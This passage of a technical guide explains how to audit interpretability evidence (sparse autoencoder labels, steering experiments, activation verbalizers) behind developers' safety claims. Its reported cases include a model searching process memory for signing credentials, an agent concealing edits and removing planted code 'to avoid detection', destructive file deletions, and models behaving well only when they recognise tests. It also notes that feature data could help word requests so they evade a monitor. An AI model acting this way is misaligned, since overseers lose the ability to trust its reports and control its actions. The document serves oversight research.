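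Paraphrases need to be counted separately from distinct situations. If a reviewer describes ten situations in six ways each, and the feature tends to respond the same way to all six versions of a situation, the evidence is closer to ten texts than to sixty. A result of 48 out of 60 has a 95% interval of 68% to 88%, while 8 out of 10 has an interval of 49% to 94%.

### Where to find near-miss texts

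Near-miss texts are harder to write than fitting ones because the reviewer has to guess how the label might be wrong. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) use similarity to find "close negative" sentences instead of writing them, and report that these are better at showing that a label is false. They found that automatic labels tend to be too broad and leave out second meanings, and that their stricter test exposed biases in existing methods. Labels improved when the explainer had to build them from set components and refine them over several rounds, using a tree search over alternatives.

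A reviewer who has no activating examples could adapt the idea by starting from the fitting texts:

1. Use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, on the fitting texts and on a large public corpus.
2. For each fitting text, collect the corpus sentences with the most similar vectors.
3. Have two people remove every sentence that fits the label.
4. Keep the rest as near-miss texts.

For "Don't mention the redundancies to anyone yet", the closest sentences might include news reports of redundancies, instructions to tell everyone, and confidentiality clauses. The confidentiality clauses would reveal the second meaning of feature 812, even if the reviewer had never thought of contracts. But the search would miss them if the corpus had no contracts, as may be the case with a collection of novels and chat logs.

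The developer can help without releasing any text by sending the reviewer the labels of the feature's neighbours, the features whose decoder directions are most similar. EleutherAI used a feature's neighbours to find close negatives. If the nearest neighbour of a "concealment" feature is labelled "deleting temporary files", the reviewer knows to write some texts about routine deletion.

### Features that appeared to represent reasoning

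Near-miss tests can overturn labels that seem well supported. Several research groups have identified "reasoning" features by picking those that differ most between step-by-step solutions and other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether such features respond to reasoning or to the phrases that accompany it, such as "wait" and "let us". They took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

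The researchers first inserted a few of each feature's most activating words or short phrases into ordinary text. This raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. Those figures include small effects and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words, which makes an effect easier to find. In the three main models, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect.

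Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples for 248 of the features that had passed. It used each feature's activating examples to propose a pattern the feature might detect, then wrote two kinds of text. The first kind had the pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a false alarm if the feature's activation exceeded half its highest value on the original reasoning samples. The second kind paraphrased the reasoning without the pattern, and counted as a miss if the activation stayed below 5% of that value.

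Gemini classified none of the 248 features as genuine reasoning features, with high confidence in 236 cases. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or formal phrases such as "The problem asks".

A search like this shows that counterexamples exist, but not how common they are. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind. Even a feature that responded correctly to 95% of paraphrases would, on average, produce three misses in 60 attempts. Reviewers should therefore measure error rates on a set of texts fixed in advance, and use searches to find out what kind of mistake a feature makes. The search would also be harder for an outside reviewer than for Gemini, which could read the activating examples.

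Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why an SAE might learn the phrase but not the behaviour. In their simplified model, text about reasoning produces a signal with two parts: the stock phrase, which always points in the same direction, and a part that varies with how the reasoning is worded and spreads over m directions. The SAE's penalty on activation subtracts λ/2 from the strength of every direction and sets any strength below λ/2 to zero.

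Let both parts have a total strength of 1, and let λ be 0.5, so the penalty removes 0.25. The phrase keeps 0.75 of its strength. If the other part spreads over 100 directions, it has a strength of only about 0.1 in each, and almost all of it disappears. For a total strength of b, the expected share of its energy (strength squared) that survives is at most:

√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

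In this example u is 2.5 and at most 1.4% survives, whereas the phrase keeps 56% of its energy (0.75²). The calculation shows only that the penalty can favour a fixed phrase over a varied behaviour, because real SAEs learn their directions and are more complicated.

Concealment also takes many forms and often comes with stock phrases, such as "clean up" or "leave no trace". Anthropic used contrastive pairs, a similar selection method, to find some of the features it used to monitor Mythos Preview. The texts in each pair were similar, so they should have fewer accidental differences than mathematical solutions and web pages do. Still, a reviewer can easily insert these phrases into harmless text and see whether a concealment feature fires.

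### A worked audit

In this invented example, a reviewer audits feature 812. The developer has claimed that a coding agent was treating an edit to a configuration file as a secret, because the feature fired during the edit. The reviewer agrees on a threshold with the developer, writes 60 texts that fit the label, each about a different situation, and takes 300 near-miss texts from a corpus of conversations and fiction.

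The feature fires on 48 of the 60 fitting texts, a hit rate of 80% with a 95% interval of 68% to 88%.

The feature fires on none of the 300 near-miss texts, so the reviewer can be about 95% confident that it fires on fewer than 1% of such texts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

An average hit rate can hide a low rate on one kind of text. The reviewer had planned for 15 of the fitting texts to be about secrets in coding sessions, such as a comment asking colleagues not to mention a leaked password. The feature fires on only 6 of these 15 (40%), compared with 42 of the other 45 (93%). With so few texts, the interval for coding sessions runs from 20% to 64%. The hit rate in coding sessions is probably too low for the developer to conclude that a coding agent was not concealing anything because the feature did not fire.

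We still don't know what share of the feature's firings the label describes, and the developer's claim depends on that share. Feature 812 could produce exactly these results even though 60% of its firings are on contract clauses, because the reviewer's near-miss texts contained no contracts.

The audit's figures are consistent with almost any coverage. Suppose one text in 1,000 is a request for secrecy and the hit rate is 80%. Coverage is then about 7% if the false-alarm rate across all other texts is 1%, and about 99% if that rate is 0.001%. Finding no firings in 300 texts is not enough to distinguish these two rates. The test also doesn't directly measure how the feature responds to texts unlike the ones tested.

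Several other questions remain open:

- Does the feature behave differently after thousands of tokens of earlier context?
- Does it have a rare second meaning in code?
- Which words in the agent's transcript made it fire?
- Did the firing affect what the agent did?

### With a corpus that the reviewer supplies

To estimate label coverage, a reviewer needs a sample of real firings, including firings that nobody would think to test for. The developer can provide one without releasing any text of its own. The reviewer sends a large corpus, and the developer runs the model on it and returns the positions where the feature fired, with the activations. The reviewer then looks up those passages in their copy of the corpus.

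The earlier calculation suggests that a reader needs about 300 firings of a feature to find its rare meanings. If the feature fires once per 100,000 tokens, collecting that many takes about 30 million tokens. If the developer records every feature in the claim during the same run, auditing 20 features takes little more computing than auditing one.

Feature 812 fires on 2% of passages, so 15,000 passages would yield about 300 firings. If 120 of them are requests for secrecy and 180 are contract clauses, label coverage is 40%, with a 95% interval of 35% to 46%. This result would contradict any impression from the first audit that the label was sound. The developer could correct the label, but would also have to withdraw the claim about the configuration file or find other support for it.

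The reviewer should randomly sample the passages that activate the feature rather than start with the strongest activations. It also helps to mix in passages that don't activate it and have someone classify the whole set before learning which ones do. Someone who knows that a passage activated a secrecy feature is likely to find a hint of secrecy in it.

The reviewer can use the same corpus to check the hit rate. Without using the activations, the reviewer searches it for natural passages that fit the label, then counts how many appear on the developer's list. These passages are longer and messier than texts written for a test, and closer to the text a model processes in use.

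Label coverage depends on the mix of texts, so coverage measured on a web corpus is a poor guide to coverage on agent transcripts. If the model is commercially available, a reviewer can give it coding tasks through its public interface and use those transcripts. The reviewer owns them, so confidentiality is not a problem, but they may include less misconduct than the transcripts the developer's claim covers.

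Developers may worry about sharing a long list of positions, because it shows in detail what a feature responds to, and someone could use it to word a request to avoid triggering a monitor. A confidentiality agreement or a limit on the number of features would reduce that risk.

Researchers have done most of this testing on open models, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-2 XL. No developer appears to have published the results of such an exchange for a closed model.

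Synthetic examples are a poor substitute for a corpus. Tigges and colleagues used their descriptions of Qwen neurons to write texts that activate those neurons very strongly, and *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes a model that writes activating texts when given only a feature's direction. The 2026 study tested labels written from its synthetic texts on 512 SAE features. These labels matched 38% of the held-out passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for labels written from another source of examples. They also matched fewer of the passages that did not activate it, which is typical of labels that are too narrow. Choosing a more diverse set of synthetic texts did not close the gap. Synthetic texts can show something that a feature responds to, but not what share of its activations that accounts for.

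### With the examples kept inside the company

Sometimes the developer can't release any of the relevant texts, such as transcripts of internal coding work. People inside the company can then classify the examples and give the reviewer only the counts.

The reviewer writes a rubric for deciding whether a passage fits the label, with examples of borderline cases. From the transcripts that the claim covers, the developer randomly samples passages where the feature fired, mixes them with passages where it didn't, and removes the activations. Staff who don't know which passages are which, and who preferably had no part in writing the label, then apply the rubric. The share of passages with firings that they judge to fit the label is an estimate of label coverage. A language model could apply the rubric instead, using the reviewer's prompt, but it should be a different model from the one that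 wrote the label, because a labelling model might produce misleading labels.

Errors by the raters can distort the result considerably. If raters are wrong on a share e of passages, whatever the passage, the coverage they report will be:

reported coverage = c·(1 − e) + (1 − c)·e

Here c is the true coverage. At the 13% error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues measured, a label with 95% coverage would appear to have about 83%, and one with 40% would appear to have about 43%. The reviewer can estimate e by adding passages with known answers to the set, and then correct for it. If e is 13% and the reported coverage is 83%, the true figure is (0.83 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.26), or about 95%.

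Silent passages need more care, because so few of them fit the label. Oikarinen and colleagues combine raters' answers using Bayes' rule, which accounts for how common the concept is. Suppose 1% of silent passages fit, each rater is wrong 13% of the time, and the errors are independent. If two of three raters accept a passage, a majority vote would count it as fitting, but the chance that it fits is only about 6%. If all three accept it, the chance rises to about 75%. For a passage with an even chance of fitting beforehand, two acceptances out of three would raise that chance to 87%.

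If the rubric is unclear, all three raters may misread it the same way, so their errors won't be independent. The developer should report how often the raters disagreed and on which rules.

Psychologists and medical researchers would recognise most of this procedure, but no developer is known to have used it to let an outsider check a safety feature. Its main weakness is that the developer draws the sample and reports the counts, so the reviewer has to trust that nobody left out unfavourable passages or repeated the test until the result improved.

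### With a trusted outside evaluator

An independent evaluator with access to the company's systems could draw the sample and check the counts. Developers have begun to allow such access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements for METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce to work on site in a secure environment.

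None of the published plans mentions checking feature labels, and no outside evaluator is known to have published an audit of a frontier developer's labels. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models subvert the people or systems that control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's alignment evaluations.

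Goodfire's assignment comes closest. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Goodfire's researchers will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to help monitor and debug training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also argues that the programme as a whole falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators employee-level access.

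Evaluators have already asked for the access that a label audit needs. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research asks for intermediate activations, and for outside evaluators to get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators had. It suggests protected, isolated environments for sensitive work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already counts activations, where appropriate, as part of adequate access for a developer's in-house evaluators. If a developer's staff used labelled features to reach a conclusion in a system card, equivalent access would let outsiders test the same features.

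*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends that these assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. A label audit would fit under monitoring if the developer uses the features to flag transcripts, or under alignment if it uses them to explain transcripts.

Outside access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose the fact that there were redactions, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment for much of the reasoning.

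A label audit should be easier to publish because its results are mostly counts. "The feature fired on 48 of 60 fitting texts" contains no information about users or training data, and the reviewer can also release the 60 texts. For withheld examples, the evaluator could publish the rubric, the sampling rule, the number of passages in each category and the raters' error rate. If the developer agrees before the work starts not to redact those four items, that would prevent a dispute after an unfavourable result.

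## Test whether the feature affects behaviour as its label implies

Even if the audits show that feature 812 fires almost only on requests for secrecy, the developer can't conclude that the feature made the coding agent hide its edit. The label describes the texts on which the feature fires, not how the feature affects the model's output.

Claims about a model's motives depend on whether the feature affects its behaviour. "The agent hid the edit because it was treating it as a secret" implies that the agent would have been less likely to hide the edit without the secrecy feature. Claims about awareness also depend on this, though less directly. If a feature fires on the word "sneaky" but doesn't affect what the model writes afterwards, it is weak evidence that the model knew it was being deceptive.

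### Labels for inputs and labels for effects

An input label describes when a feature fires, while an effect label describes how the output changes when the feature is strengthened. The same feature can need a different label for each. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats Anthropic's feature experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and tests a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". If strengthening a coffee feature makes a model write about coffee, "coffee" is a good effect label, but the experiment would not show that the feature also fires on coffins.

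The lists of output tokens in the Mythos Preview card give a little information about a feature's effects, but they cover only its direct effect on the next token. Later layers can also use the feature in ways the lists leave out, such as to start a refusal.

Paulo and colleagues proposed an intervention score for effect labels. The model continues a set of text openings twice, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A second language model then calculates how probable the label z is after reading each continuation:

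intervention score = average of [log p(z | steered continuation) − log p(z | normal continuation)]

If the label has a probability of 0.1% after the normal continuation and 2% after the steered one, that pair contributes ln 20, or about 3.0. Stronger steering has more obvious effects on the text, so scores are comparable only between interventions that change the model's next-token probabilities by similar amounts. Paulo and colleagues found that the method could explain some features that methods based on activating texts could not. A feature with a poor detection score may therefore still have an effect that people can describe.

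The score can be misleading for a safety feature because it measures what the output is about, while a safety test has to count the model's actions. Suppose that strengthening an "unsafe code" feature makes a model refuse a task and warn that the code is unsafe. The warning fits the feature's label, so the score is high, even though strengthening it has made the model safer.

### Removing, swapping and steering

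Three experiments change a feature inside a running model. With x as the activation vector, fᵢ(x) as the feature's activation and dᵢ as its decoder direction:

- Removal subtracts the feature's contribution: x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ
- Swapping gives the feature the value it had on another input, y: x′ = x + (fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ
- Steering adds a chosen amount of the direction: x′ = x + s dᵢ

Some researchers steer by clamping, which fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value α. In the second formula, α replaces fᵢ(y). All of these methods leave the rest of the activation vector unchanged. Replacing x with the SAE's whole reconstruction would also introduce the SAE's errors, which could themselves change the behaviour.

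*Steering LLMs?* (2026) explains why the direction comes from the decoder. The SAE uses the decoder's direction to rebuild the activation, whereas the encoder's weights only have to detect the feature and so may reflect more than the signal of interest.

For feature 812, an invented test could go as follows:

1. The developer cuts the agent's transcript just before its final report and has the model write the report 200 times. It leaves out the edit in 60 of them.
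2. The developer writes down a prediction. If the feature drives the concealment, removing it should lower that number.
3. With the feature removed, the model leaves out the edit in 56 of 200 reports. The drop is two percentage points, with a 95% interval from an 11-point drop to a 7-point rise.
4. The developer finds a similar session in which the agent reported its edit and the feature stayed at zero. Giving the feature its value from the first session should make omissions more common.
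5. The developer steers at several strengths, positive and negative, and repeats this with random directions of the same length.

The result of step 3 is too imprecise to support strong conclusions. With 2,000 reports in each group, the interval would be about three points either way.

Even a precisely estimated null result from removing a feature would not rule out that the feature affects behaviour, because other features with similar directions might produce the same effect. The developer can check for this by removing them together. Steering can instead overstate a feature's effect, because the chosen strength may be far beyond anything that occurs naturally. Swapping stays within the natural range, and Huang and colleagues used it for this kind of test on GPT-2 XL's neurons.

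### Features that steer but never fire

A feature can steer a model towards a concept without firing on it. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, showed this with a toy model that had to compress 32 known properties into eight numbers. The model represented 22 of them well. Bal looked for the SAE feature whose direction best matched each property, then tested removing it and steering with it.

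Some features never fired when the property was present, so removing them changed nothing. These "causally inert" features made up 17 of the 22 matches in a badly trained SAE and 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Some of these matches had almost perfectly aligned directions.

Steering and removal can give different results when a model stores two properties as opposite ends of one direction. A model short of space can do this with properties that seldom occur together, such as rain at +1 and drought at −1. Suppose the SAE learns a feature that points towards drought. Researchers who compare directions often ignore the sign, so this feature looks like a perfect match for rain. But its activation can't go below zero, so it stays at zero on texts about rain, and removing it there changes nothing. Subtracting its direction still pushes the model towards rain. Bal found five such pairs, in which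 steering worked well and removal had no effect.

These rates come from a toy model, and the evidence from a real one is limited. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a close enough match, and one of those seven features was inert (14%, with a 95% interval of 3% to 51%). Bal matched features by direction, not by label, so the figures aren't error rates for labels. They do mean that a successful steering experiment can't establish that a feature was active in the episode under review.

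### The "unsafe and risky code" feature

A label based on the texts that activate a feature is an unreliable guide to the feature's effects on behaviour. In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic steered 29 Claude 3 Sonnet features related to social bias. Moderate steering could change the model's bias scores without much damage to its general abilities. But some features also affected kinds of bias that their labels did not mention, and the texts that activated a feature did not always predict its effects.

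The Mythos Preview card describes an episode in which the model searched a running process's memory for signing credentials. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" fired repeatedly and peaked when the model proposed the tools for reading that memory. This pattern alone does not show that the feature caused the misconduct.

Anthropic tested this by steering the feature and having the model continue the transcript many times. Strengthening the feature sharply reduced the search for credentials, often because the model called the task unsafe and declined to go on. Weakening it also reduced the search, this time because the model never considered inspecting the process and instead attempted the task by ordinary means.

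| Setting | Change to the feature | Unwanted action | What Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential search | Weakened | Less common | The model used ordinary methods |
| Credential search | Strengthened | Less common | The model refused more often |
| Some other settings | Moderately strengthened | More common | The idea may have become more salient |
| Some other settings | Strongly strengthened | Less common | Refusals took over |

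A developer who tested only weakening the feature would report that the feature promotes credential theft, while one who tested only strengthening it would report that the feature prevents theft. The label is compatible with both conclusions, so neither developer could have used it to predict the direction of the effect.

Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both an action and its bad reputation, so weak steering brings the action to mind, while strong steering triggers something like guilt and makes the model refuse. As evidence, Anthropic notes that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature's direction are all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But the similarity is slight, as those three each have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature's direction and so each account for less than 2% of its squared length.

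Almost any disturbance might stop a model from searching a process's memory for credentials, because that is an unusual course of action. This could explain part of the result, since it would also produce a drop in both directions. The refusals are evidence against this explanation, because they appeared when Anthropic strengthened the feature, and at strengths well below those that made the output incoherent. Steering with random vectors of the same length would be a better check, but Anthropic describes no such control for this experiment. The published curve also covers only one transcript.

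The experiment supports part of Anthropic's speculation that the model's drive to finish the task outweighed its assessment of the risk. If strengthening a risk feature makes the model stop, that feature can evidently restrain the model's behaviour. Anthropic gives no comparable result for the features for persistence and fallback methods, so the part about drive remains speculation.

Labels were also a poor guide to effects in another Anthropic experiment. Anthropic cut off internal coding transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files nobody had asked to delete, and had the model continue from there. Steering towards "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering towards frustration or paranoia made them less common. These vectors came from stories about characters' emotions, not from an SAE. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions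 make the model act immediately, while negative ones make it reason before acting.

In this case Anthropic also measured activations without steering, and found that positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought in similar transcripts. This agrees with the steering results, and the two together are better evidence than either alone. The two kinds of evidence conflict for the "unsafe and risky code" feature, which was most active at the worst moment of the episode but stopped the search when strengthened.

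### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a test might behave well only because it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often wrote that a scenario looked like a test, so Anthropic suppressed features linked to recognising tests and checked whether the model behaved worse.

Four of the features had become more active on misalignment tests during training. Their labels were "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". An automated pipeline wrote most of the labels in Anthropic's list of such features, but people had replaced at least three of these four. Anthropic added six more SAE features, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". It also added four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The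 following is a real scenario".

The main test was a set of 100 honeypots, scenarios that give a model an apparent chance to misbehave without being caught.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions after suppression | Claude Sonnet 4, without steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
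| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the honeypots, steering with each direction made the model remark less often on being tested, but only some directions led to misaligned actions. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, and notes that even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor. The financial-crimes result adds little, because the model rarely mentioned being tested there even without steering.

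Anthropic also suppressed ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced remarks about testing by less than suppressing the named features did, and it produced no misaligned actions. That is good evidence that the named features differ from random ones, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the features in the dictionary could each produce misaligned actions when suppressed, ten random features would still include none of them about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). The control also doesn't match the prompt-based directions, because Anthropic did not standardise their lengths.

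The choice of strength may have inflated the results, because Anthropic tuned it case by case to get the largest visible effects without seriously degrading the output. Anthropic calls for more systematic methods. A developer can avoid the problem by choosing the strength on one set of prompts and reporting results on another.

Steering at a tuned strength also does not show how much the features matter in ordinary use. To test this, Anthropic collected 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier snapshot of the model. Among those that did not mention a test, the features' activations predicted misaligned behaviour better than chance, but only weakly. So the features probably explain a small part of why the model behaved well in some responses and badly in others.

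### Hua's alternative explanation

Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature had some of the strongest effects. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing it led the model to train on user data marked "do not use" and to accept the poisoning of villages downstream of a mine as a trade-off. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua welcomes the experiments but suspects that the feature gives the model a generally bad impression of the user, which may lead it to refuse whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

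Hua points out that a feature can affect refusal even if its direction doesn't resemble the refusal direction. For example, a feature might be active in layer 6, and a component in layer 9 might read it and write to the refusal direction. Comparing the two directions would not reveal this effect.

Anthropic had considered a similar possibility, that its directions mix evaluation awareness with good or bad conduct. It thought this unlikely, partly because the features' activating examples did not seem to be about ethics. But this argument relies on input labels, and the "unsafe and risky code" feature shows that such labels can reveal little about a feature's effects.

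Some of Anthropic's results fit Hua's explanation. In the longer conversations, the model mostly became more willing to go along with harmful instructions, and did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. A model that had become less suspicious of its users would behave in the same way. Researchers could test between the explanations by suppressing the feature on suspicious requests that the model has strong reason to think are real. If suppression makes the model refuse those requests less often too, evaluation awareness can't fully explain the effect.

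Hua thinks the distinction matters little in this case, because the main worry is a model that pursues harmful goals unprompted, and that has little to do with refusals. But Hua would find the results more convincing if they came from a direction unrelated to "evilness".

Another solution is to choose a behaviour unrelated to harm. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua's team trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model act as if it were deployed, even during an evaluation. A weaker tendency to refuse could not explain a change in type hints. The researchers also knew how the model was supposed to behave in deployment, whereas nobody knows how Claude Sonnet 4.5 would act if it were certain that a honeypot was real.

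### Choosing random directions

If a feature's label means nothing, the chance that the feature has a larger effect than all of n random directions is 1/(n + 1). That is about 9% with ten random directions and 5% with 19. Picking the best of several named features makes a lucky result much more likely. If a developer tests ten named features against ten random directions and the labels mean nothing, a named feature will have the largest effect half the time. In the honeypot experiment, several named directions had an effect and none of the random ones did, which is harder to explain by luck.

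The kind of control matters as well as the number. When Anthropic repeated the evaluation-awareness experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, it took its control directions from pairs of sentences unrelated to evaluation, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Suppressing evaluation awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse, while the controls had smaller or statistically insignificant effects.

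Controls of this type may sometimes affect behaviour too. Smith's AI-generated news summary, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried the method on the open-weight model GLM-5. A direction based on whether a book was on the top or bottom shelf reportedly changed the rate of blackmail about as much as one designed to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led the model to remark on being tested and not to blackmail. The team still thought Anthropic's experiments were probably detecting a real effect.

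If that result holds up, one or two controls are not enough, and averaging them could hide the problem because large effects in opposite directions cancel out. A developer should plot every control separately, with both signs.

### Which version of the model

The effects of Mythos Preview's features often changed during post-training, and Anthropic saw no clear relation between a feature's effect on behaviour and how much its activation had changed. A feature that is twice as active in the final model may therefore influence behaviour more, less or in the opposite direction.

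Results can differ greatly between versions of a model. When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned actions increased much more in an earlier snapshot than in the final one. In some cases, the earlier snapshot's rate exceeded Claude Sonnet 4's. Hua notes that similar steering in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, again reduced remarks about being tested but had little effect on misaligned behaviour.

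Developers have reason to experiment on early versions of a model, which misbehave more often and so give them more to study. To test the released version, they can start it partway through an old transcript, just before the unwanted action, as Anthropic did when it compared Mythos Preview with its pretrained base. The earlier text may already make misconduct more likely, so the rates won't match those in normal use, but comparing steered and unsteered continuations is still informative.

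### What to request

A developer can provide all of the following without releasing any activating examples:

- A dose-response curve, showing how often the model takes the unwanted action at each of about seven strengths, including negative ones and zero. Refusals and incoherent outputs need separate curves, since a fall in misconduct could come from either.
- The feature's natural range, marked on the curve. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* gives strengths as direct multipliers of the feature's vector, while the Mythos Preview curve uses a fraction of the average length of the model's activation vectors. A strength of 5 means nothing until the developer states the unit and the feature's activation in the cited episode.
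- The same curve for at least 19 random directions of equal length.
- The effect of removing the feature in the cited episode, alone and together with features that have similar directions.
- The predicted direction of each effect, written down before the experiment.
- Results on the released version of the model.

Testing 20 directions at seven strengths, with 200 continuations for each combination, requires 28,000 continuations. That is practical when the model only has to write its next action or a short report, but it takes a lot of compute if every continuation is a full coding session. A developer could run fewer by testing the random directions at only three strengths, provided it chooses those strengths before seeing the named feature's curve.

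If the developer has run none of these experiments, a reviewer should ask it not to claim that the feature caused the behaviour. An accurate input label is enough to support "Feature 812 fired while the agent hid its edit", but "The agent hid its edit because it was treating the edit as a secret" also requires evidence that changing the feature changes how often the agent hides the edit.

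## Check free-text descriptions of single activations

System cards in 2026 also cite activation verbalizers, which describe one activation vector in a few sentences. When an early version of Mythos Preview ran the commands that removed its planted code, the verbalizer described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection". Unlike a feature label, that phrase applies to one token, and the verbalizer may write something different for the next. A reviewer therefore has no fixed label to score and no list of activating examples to read, and has to measure how often the verbalizer is right when it makes a given kind of statement.

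### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its verbalizers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study.

1. The researchers run text through the original model and record its activation vector h at one token, usually in a layer about two thirds of the way through.
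2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes four or five short snippets of text.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those snippets and produces a vector ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between h and ĥ. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller distance.

Step 4 doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompt to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of a passage. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

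The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training.

### What the reconstruction score shows

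A high score shows that the text contains information about the activation, because the text is the reconstructor's only input. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French lowered the score only slightly, so the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning and not in a private code.

The score does not show that every statement in a description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify an activation while wrongly explaining what it does. If an intention to deceive accounts for 1% of the variance in a model's activations, a verbalizer that never mentions the intention would lose at most about 0.01 of its score.

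*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The NLA's reconstructor turned each description into a vector, and the test compared how close these vectors were to the real activation. The verbalizer's own description gave a closer vector than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When compared with copies that had one claim changed, such as "copyright" for "trademark", it gave the closest vector only 60% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%). Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, from about 22 degrees.

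The 60% may be too low, because Denamganaï assumes that the original description is true. If the verbalizer had invented the detail that was later changed, both versions were false and neither was the right choice. The test also covers only claims about the conversation and uses only one small model.

Reconstruction scores can rise while descriptions become less useful for some purposes. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for Qwen3-8B through training. Results on every test improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model solved maths problems and when a book was written.

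### How often the descriptions are right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers, and scores rose during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. They add that a model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests compare verbalizers but don't show that reading activations adds anything.

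They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the verbalizer's claims about the input text and check them. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, and training did not reduce that rate. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Deleting a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

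A reader can catch a chronicle that a verbalizer invented by checking the transcript, but an invented motive is much harder to catch. Nobody has measured how often verbalizers invent motives when describing a deployed model's activations.

For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as leads and check them by other means. Their main cases come from Claude Opus 4.6.

| What the descriptions suggested | Independent check | Result |
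|---|---|---|
| The model answered English prompts in Russian because it took the user for a Russian speaker | Search of the training data | Some prompts had been translated into English, but their answers had not |
| The model reported its own answer to a sum and ignored a tool's wrong one | Attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature affects an output | The model drew more on the answer it had already worked out |
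| The model planned to end a couplet with "rabbit" | Change "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstruct both versions and steer with the difference | The rhyme changed about half the time |
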